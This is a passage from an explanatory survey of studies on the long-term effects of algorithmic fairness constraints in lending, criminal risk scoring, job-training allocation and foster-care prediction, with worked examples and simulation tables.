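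In the lending model of Liu and colleagues, a loan helps people who repay and hurts people who default, so the model fits neither of the two main cases. Zhang and colleagues treat such mixed cases separately and find them less predictable, since slight changes in the scores or in people's responses may reverse the conclusion.

In their first data experiment, Zhang and colleagues used credit scores and repayment rates for Black and white Americans to simulate later changes, assuming a leg-up effect throughout. Demographic parity generally produced more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. The results under equal opportunity were sensitive to the assumed chance that a qualified person stays qualified after a rejection. When that chance was low, equal opportunity worsened inequality as loans became more helpful to unqualified borrowers, but when it was high enough, the groups could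 reach equality.

Demographic parity does well here, although it was the constraint that caused active harm in the one-round experiment. Much of the difference comes from the assumptions about default, since in this experiment a loan improves even an unqualified borrower's prospects.

The second experiment used records from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending, and applied no fairness constraint. In the model, being "qualified" meant reoffending, and the favourable decision meant imprisonment. Zhang and colleagues tried 125 sets of assumed responses in which prison reduced later reoffending. In 29% of them, the reoffending rate oscillated instead of settling, because a high rate leads to more imprisonment, which lowers the rate and so leads to less imprisonment in the next round. In such cases, the long-term effect of a rule depends on when someone measures it.

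### When approvals change who applies

None of these lending models lets a bank's past decisions affect who applies for a loan. The simulator in *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) does, and it tracks wealth instead of credit scores. Its population is 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting data from a public set of income records. The women, who are group A here, start with less wealth.

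In the model, a borrower who repays becomes wealthier, while a default or a rejection leaves wealth unchanged. Lending too freely therefore can't make a group poorer, so the active harm that Liu and colleagues found can't occur. The model adds feedback through applications. A group applies more often when its mean wealth is higher relative to the whole population, and each approval encourages further applications for a while. A group that the bank often refuses applies less, which leaves the bank with less data about it.

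Palit and colleagues trained simulated banks by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and then let them lend for 3,000 episodes of 200 decision steps each. Some banks were trained only to maximize profit, while others were also penalized for unequal true positive rates or for unequal mean wealth. The table shows averages over ten runs for a learning method that accounts for how lending changes later applications.

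| Bank's objective | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth gain ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.67 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 3.98 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

Equal opportunity barely changed the wealth gap, and the difference of 94 is well within the variation between runs. The bank met the constraint early. After that, the penalty had almost no influence, and the bank behaved much like one that sought only profit. Men started wealthier and applied more. They eventually filed four times as many applications as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given episode peaked at about 5% to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. The constraint covered only people who applied, so the bank could satisfy it while women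 gradually stopped applying.

The penalty for unequal wealth continued to have an effect because the wealth gap tended to reopen. The penalty nearly eliminated the gap but reduced profit by about a third. It also spread loans more widely within each group. Almost everyone received at least one, whereas the objectives that used true positive rates left 15% to 26% of each group without any.

Targeting wealth did not by itself close the gap. When the bank's objective rewarded a higher mean wealth for whichever group was poorer, the final gap was 3,082, and women's wealth grew about ten times as much as men's. The learning method also affected the gap. Even with the penalty for unequal wealth, a standard method that ignored the effect of lending on applications left an average gap of 745, and the result varied widely between runs.

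Palit and colleagues present the equal-opportunity result as a reproduction of the harm that D'Amour and colleagues found, and add that the profit-maximising bank was equally harmful. In the 100-step lending study, however, equal opportunity left a wider gap than profit maximisation did. In Eutopia the two policies left about the same gap, so the constraint failed to help women but did not set them further behind.

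## What must be known to choose a rule for its later effects?

Demographic parity and equal opportunity restrict a bank's decisions in the hope of a better result for group A. Liu and colleagues outline a more direct alternative, in which the bank chooses the rule that raises group A's mean score the most, subject to a cap on the profit it gives up.

The best rule is again a threshold rule, so only the selection rate remains to choose. As the bank lowers its cutoff from the profit-maximising level, A's mean rises until the outcome curve peaks, and each further loan costs the bank more. The bank should stop at the peak or at its cap, whichever comes first:

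selection rate in A = the smaller of (the rate at which A's mean score peaks) and (the highest rate the bank can afford).

In the four-band example, the curve peaks at a lending rate of 30%. To raise the rate from 20% to 30%, the bank must lend to the whole 0.7 band, which costs it 0.05 per member of group A. With a cap of 0.02, it can lend to 24% of the group, and A's mean rises by 10.8 points. With a cap of 0.05, it reaches the peak and the mean rises by 11.25 points; raising the cap further changes nothing. The size of group B doesn't affect these results, although under demographic parity it could push the bank to a 70% rate.

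The bank has to know how a loan changes a borrower's score. Suppose a default lowers a score by 200 points, but the bank believes the drop is 150. A loan to a borrower with a 0.7 chance of repaying then lowers the expected score by 7.5 points, when the bank expects it to add 7.5. The bank gives up profit to lend to 30% of group A, and the group's mean score rises by 8.75 points, less than the 9.5 it would have gained from unconstrained lending. Liu and colleagues accept that regulators could use this approach only as far as the model of outcomes is accurate.

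A bank's records don't easily supply such a model. They show what happened to people after they borrowed, but not what would have happened to them without a loan. Randomly assigning loans solves this problem, but just comparing borrowers with non-borrowers doesn't, since people may borrow because they expect trouble or because they are unusually enterprising.

### A randomised second look

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, describe an experiment with a South African lender that charged about 200% a year on four-month loans. The median loan was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's gross monthly income. The lender normally rejected half of its new applicants. Loan officers sorted the rejected applicants into clearly unacceptable and marginal cases, and a computer randomly assigned marginal cases to approval or rejection. The sample had 787 applicants, according to Innovations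 for Poverty Action's *Small Consumer Loans for the Working Poor in South Africa*.

The loan officers had financial reasons to be cautious and approved only 53% of the applicants whom the computer had assigned to approval. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone assigned to approval with everyone assigned to rejection, which preserves the random assignment. Because only about half of the first group was approved, the effect on an actual borrower is roughly twice the difference between the two groups.

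The effects of loans have been measured for applicants just below a lender's cutoff, the people whose treatment a fairness constraint is most likely to change. After 6 to 12 months, applicants assigned to approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry. After 15 to 27 months, they were more likely to have a credit score, but the loans had no effect on the score itself, so a bank that judged the loans by mean score alone would have missed the benefits.

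The effect on mental health is less clear. The 2008 paper reports worse depression and stress, while J-PAL's summary of the experiment, *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa*, reports more stress but fewer symptoms of depression among men.

There was also some evidence that the marginal loans made money, though much less than ordinary ones. If so, the lender had set its cutoff too high even for maximizing its own profit, whereas the bank in the basic model already makes every profitable loan.

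The experiment didn't test a fairness constraint, and it can't show what happens further below the cutoff, where demographic parity may require a bank to lend. Its results also may not apply to other markets. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, randomised loans to marginal small-business owners in Manila and found no support for the usual claim that credit increases profits, business size and household consumption.

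### Fairness constraints in job training

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, studied the fairness constraints themselves, using Swiss records of people unemployed in 2003. Some public employment services score people's risk of long-term unemployment to decide whom to help first. In these records, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, so women are group A here.

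Only these unemployment outcomes are measured. Zezulka and Genin estimated how each of six programs, such as computer courses, would affect each person's risk of unemployment. By their estimates, the best programs lowered the risk by about 11 percentage points on average, while job-search and employment programs raised it by two to three. They then trained risk scores with and without fairness constraints, and simulated an agency using the scores to allocate program places among 32,148 people. The agency gave priority either to those at highest risk, as in Flanders, or to those in the middle of the risk range, as an Austrian proposal suggested.

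The calculation combines old data with a new rule:

new unemployment rate for a gender = Σ (rate among similar people in the same program) × (share of such people) × (chance that the new rule sends them to that program),

where the sum runs over all types of people and all programs. The first two terms come from the records, and only the last one changes with the rule.

Under every combination of choices, scores constrained by demographic parity or equal opportunity left a larger gap between women and men than unconstrained scores did. Women have higher unconstrained risk scores on average, so more of them get places in the effective programs. The constraints pull women's scores toward men's, which understates women's risk and splits the places about equally.

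Suppose a program has 100 places for a population of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and lowers each participant's risk by 11 percentage points. If 60 places go to women, the women's rate falls by 0.66 points and the men's by 0.44, so the gap narrows by 0.22. Demographic parity would split the places equally, so both rates would fall by 0.55 points and the gap would stay the same. In the lending model, demographic parity could harm group A by giving it too many loans, whereas here it gives women too few places to narrow the gap.

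The size of the effect depends on the estimates. Caseworkers did not assign people to programs at random, so Zezulka and Genin have to assume that the records include everything that influenced both a person's assignment and their later employment. They also assume that a program stays equally effective when more people attend, although some simulations expand capacity up to fivefold. This assumption would fail if trainees mostly took jobs from other job-seekers. Finally, they ignore any effect of the policy on who becomes unemployed later.

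### A test before deployment

An institution may have records of later outcomes but no formula that connects them to its decisions. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm, ELF, for this situation. To use it, a bank would need each past applicant's characteristics and group, the old model's decision, the probability with which the model made that decision, and a measure of the applicant's later well-being, such as their savings rate after two years.

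ELF has to estimate what would have happened under a new model from outcomes that the old one produced. It does this by importance sampling, which gives each past outcome the weight

(probability of that decision under the new model) ÷ (probability under the old model).

Suppose the old model approved one type of applicant 25% of the time and the new one would approve 75%. Each approved applicant then gets a weight of 3, and each rejected applicant a weight of 1/3. If approval raised later savings by 10 units and rejection left them unchanged, 25 approvals among 100 applicants give a weighted average gain of 25 × 3 × 10 ÷ 100 = 7.5 units. The new model would produce the same average gain.

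ELF splits the data in two and trains a candidate model on one part. It uses the other part to calculate a cautious lower limit for each group's average later outcome. If every limit is above a level the user chose, such as the average under the old model, ELF returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The user also sets the acceptable probability of returning a harmful model, for example 10%.

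The guarantee holds only if decisions still affect people as they did when the data were collected, which is a strong condition when outcomes take years to appear. The old model must also have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. A bank with a fixed credit score cutoff of 720 never lent to anyone with a score of 680, so no weighting of its records can show the effect of such a loan.

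Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in American foster care, with a model that predicted who would find a full-time job. They simulated the delayed impact with a formula that combined the model's prediction with random noise. In 500 trials with a 10% limit, ELF never returned a model that violated the delayed-impact conditions. Models trained under static fairness constraints always violated at least the condition for Black youth. ELF was less accurate with little data, reaching 83% on 1,000 records compared with over 90% for the other methods. With 4,096 records, it returned a model in 91% of trials.

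The test was easier than lending in one respect, because in its synthetic formula a favourable prediction always improved a person's later outcome. A new model therefore passed, in effect, if it gave each group at least as many favourable predictions as the old one. In lending, more approvals may make the outcome worse because borrowers can default.

### Estimating outcomes for rejected applicants

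ELF's training data also contain the correct label for every person, including those who received an unfavourable prediction. Lenders have only selective labels, since they see whether someone repays only if they approve the loan. They could predict the missing outcomes, but a May 2026 paper by Valdrighi and colleagues shows how prediction errors can hide a gap between groups.

Imagine 100 people in group A, of whom 40 would repay. The bank lends to 20 of those 40 and rejects 70 people overall, so the true positive rate is 50%. If the bank's model predicts that 30 of the rejected people would repay, when only 20 would, the bank calculates a rate of 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. If group B's true rate is 40% and the predictions for B are accurate, the bank sees equal rates where there is a gap of 10 points. In general,

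measured rate = true rate × [1 − (rejection rate × average prediction error) ÷ predicted share who would repay],

where the average error covers only rejected people. The same error therefore does more damage in a group that the bank rejects more often.

The bank can't check these errors directly, but it can estimate them by giving more weight to accepted applicants who resemble the rejected ones. This works only if everyone the bank might reject had some chance of being accepted earlier. The proposed algorithm, SELLF, therefore adds two penalties to the profit objective when it trains a lending policy. One applies when the measured gap exceeds half the permitted gap, which leaves room for prediction error. The other applies when rejected applicants differ too much from those accepted in the past, which encourages the bank to approve some uncertain cases.

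Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a lending simulation with ten credit scores. Each bank started with 1,000 units of money, and the permitted gap in true positive rates was 5 percentage points. The table shows averages over ten runs.

| Simulated bank | Gap in true positive rates (points) | Average balance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit | 38 | 1,625 |
| Fairness method that checks accepted applicants only | 37 | 1,627 |
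| Same method with every true outcome revealed | 5 | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 | 1,246 |
| SELLF, but never approving the least likely cases | 5 | 1,326 |

The method in the second row behaved like a profit-maximiser because the gap it could measure was always zero. SELLF closed most of the real gap without access to the hidden outcomes, but this reduced profit considerably. It was less successful in the school simulation, where the aim was equal chances of passing an exam. It left a gap of 12 points there, compared with 15 under the method that ignored fairness, and no method brought the gap down to 5.

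All this exploration took place in simulation, over 500,000 training steps. A real bank would have to lend to people who might default to learn about them, much as the South African lender did. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable where decisions have serious consequences, and suggest adapting the method to historical data.

### When a fairer rule costs the lender nothing

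In most of the models so far, fairness costs the bank money. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (November 2026), the same three researchers show that this cost can disappear once borrowers' scores have changed. Their bank chooses cutoffs on current data by minimising

(1 − λ) × (bank's loss) + λ × (unfairness),

where the fairness weight λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the bank simply maximises profit. On current data, a higher weight can make the rule fairer only at the bank's expense. The bank then applies its rule, scores change as in the one-round lending model, and it applies the same cutoffs to the changed population. A rule is dominated if a fairer one does at least as well in this second round on both counts, profit and fairness, and better on one.

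The argument turns on the applicant at the bank's break-even point, which is a repayment probability of 0.8 in the earlier examples. If that person repays, let the probability rise to 0.9, where the next loan earns 0.5 on average. If the person defaults, the bank refuses the next loan and loses nothing more. Acceptance is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the bank in the second round. Had the bank rejected the applicant, it would have done so again and earned nothing. In general,

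second-round gain = (loss on a default) × (repayment probability after repaying − break-even probability).

This is positive whenever repaying raises the score, so the bank gains in the second round by lowering group A's cutoff slightly. The lower cutoff doesn't reduce fairness either, because new borrowers who repay remain acceptable and those who default are rejected, as they would have been anyway.

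The comparison leaves out the bank's first-round loss, which is tiny near the break-even point but grows further below it. The bank expects to lose 0.25 on a first loan to an applicant with a repayment probability of 0.75. If repaying raises that probability by ten percentage points, the bank expects to recover only 0.19 in the second round. The fairer rule does better on the paper's measure, but the bank is worse off over the two rounds.

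Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants using the 2003 credit-score data, with a default costing the bank five times what a repaid loan earned. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points and a rejection lowered it by 50, while the gain from repayment varied. In these runs, they measured unfairness as the rejection rate of the worse-off group.

| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights dominated | Cutoff for Black applicants, from about 655 | Repayment probability above which a loan raises the expected score |
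|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | Below about 0.09 | About 620 | 0.80 |
| 75 | Below about 0.19 | About 580 | 0.67 |
| 150 | Below about 0.27 | About 550 | 0.50 |

The third column gives the cutoff at the lowest weight that was not dominated. The simulation rescales profit and fairness before combining them, so the weights have no natural unit and the cutoffs are easier to interpret. The cutoff for white applicants did not change.

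The gain disappeared when the bank minimised the difference between the groups' rejection rates instead. It could then reduce unfairness by rejecting more white applicants, and their cutoff rose from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. The bank lost future profit on white applicants, who made up 88% of the population, and this loss outweighed its gain on Black applicants. With a repayment gain of 75 points, its second-round loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

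A bank that judges itself by accuracy may also seem to improve because its borrowers have become less likely to repay. Rejecting someone who would have repaid counts as an error, so rejecting a person with a 0.5 probability of repaying adds half an error on average. If the bank first lends to that person and a default lowers the probability to 0.2, the next rejection adds only 0.2 errors on average. In a simulation where scores could only fall, extra lending made Black applicants less likely to repay and the bank more accurate, but it did not increase the bank's profit.

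These results are compatible with the active harm that Liu and colleagues found, because the two studies consider different amounts of extra lending. If a default loses the bank five times what a repaid loan earns, the bank stops lending when the probability of repayment falls below about 0.83. If repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150, a loan raises the expected score as long as that probability is above 0.67. A small fairness weight can add loans between these two thresholds, which help borrowers on average and cost the bank little. Demographic parity can extend lending well below 0.67, where the added loans lower the group's mean score.

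Dominance is based on the bank's losses and the groups' rejection rates, not mean scores, so it doesn't guarantee that a fairer rule stays within that range. The 50-point penalty for rejection also makes extra lending look better than it did in the 2018 model.
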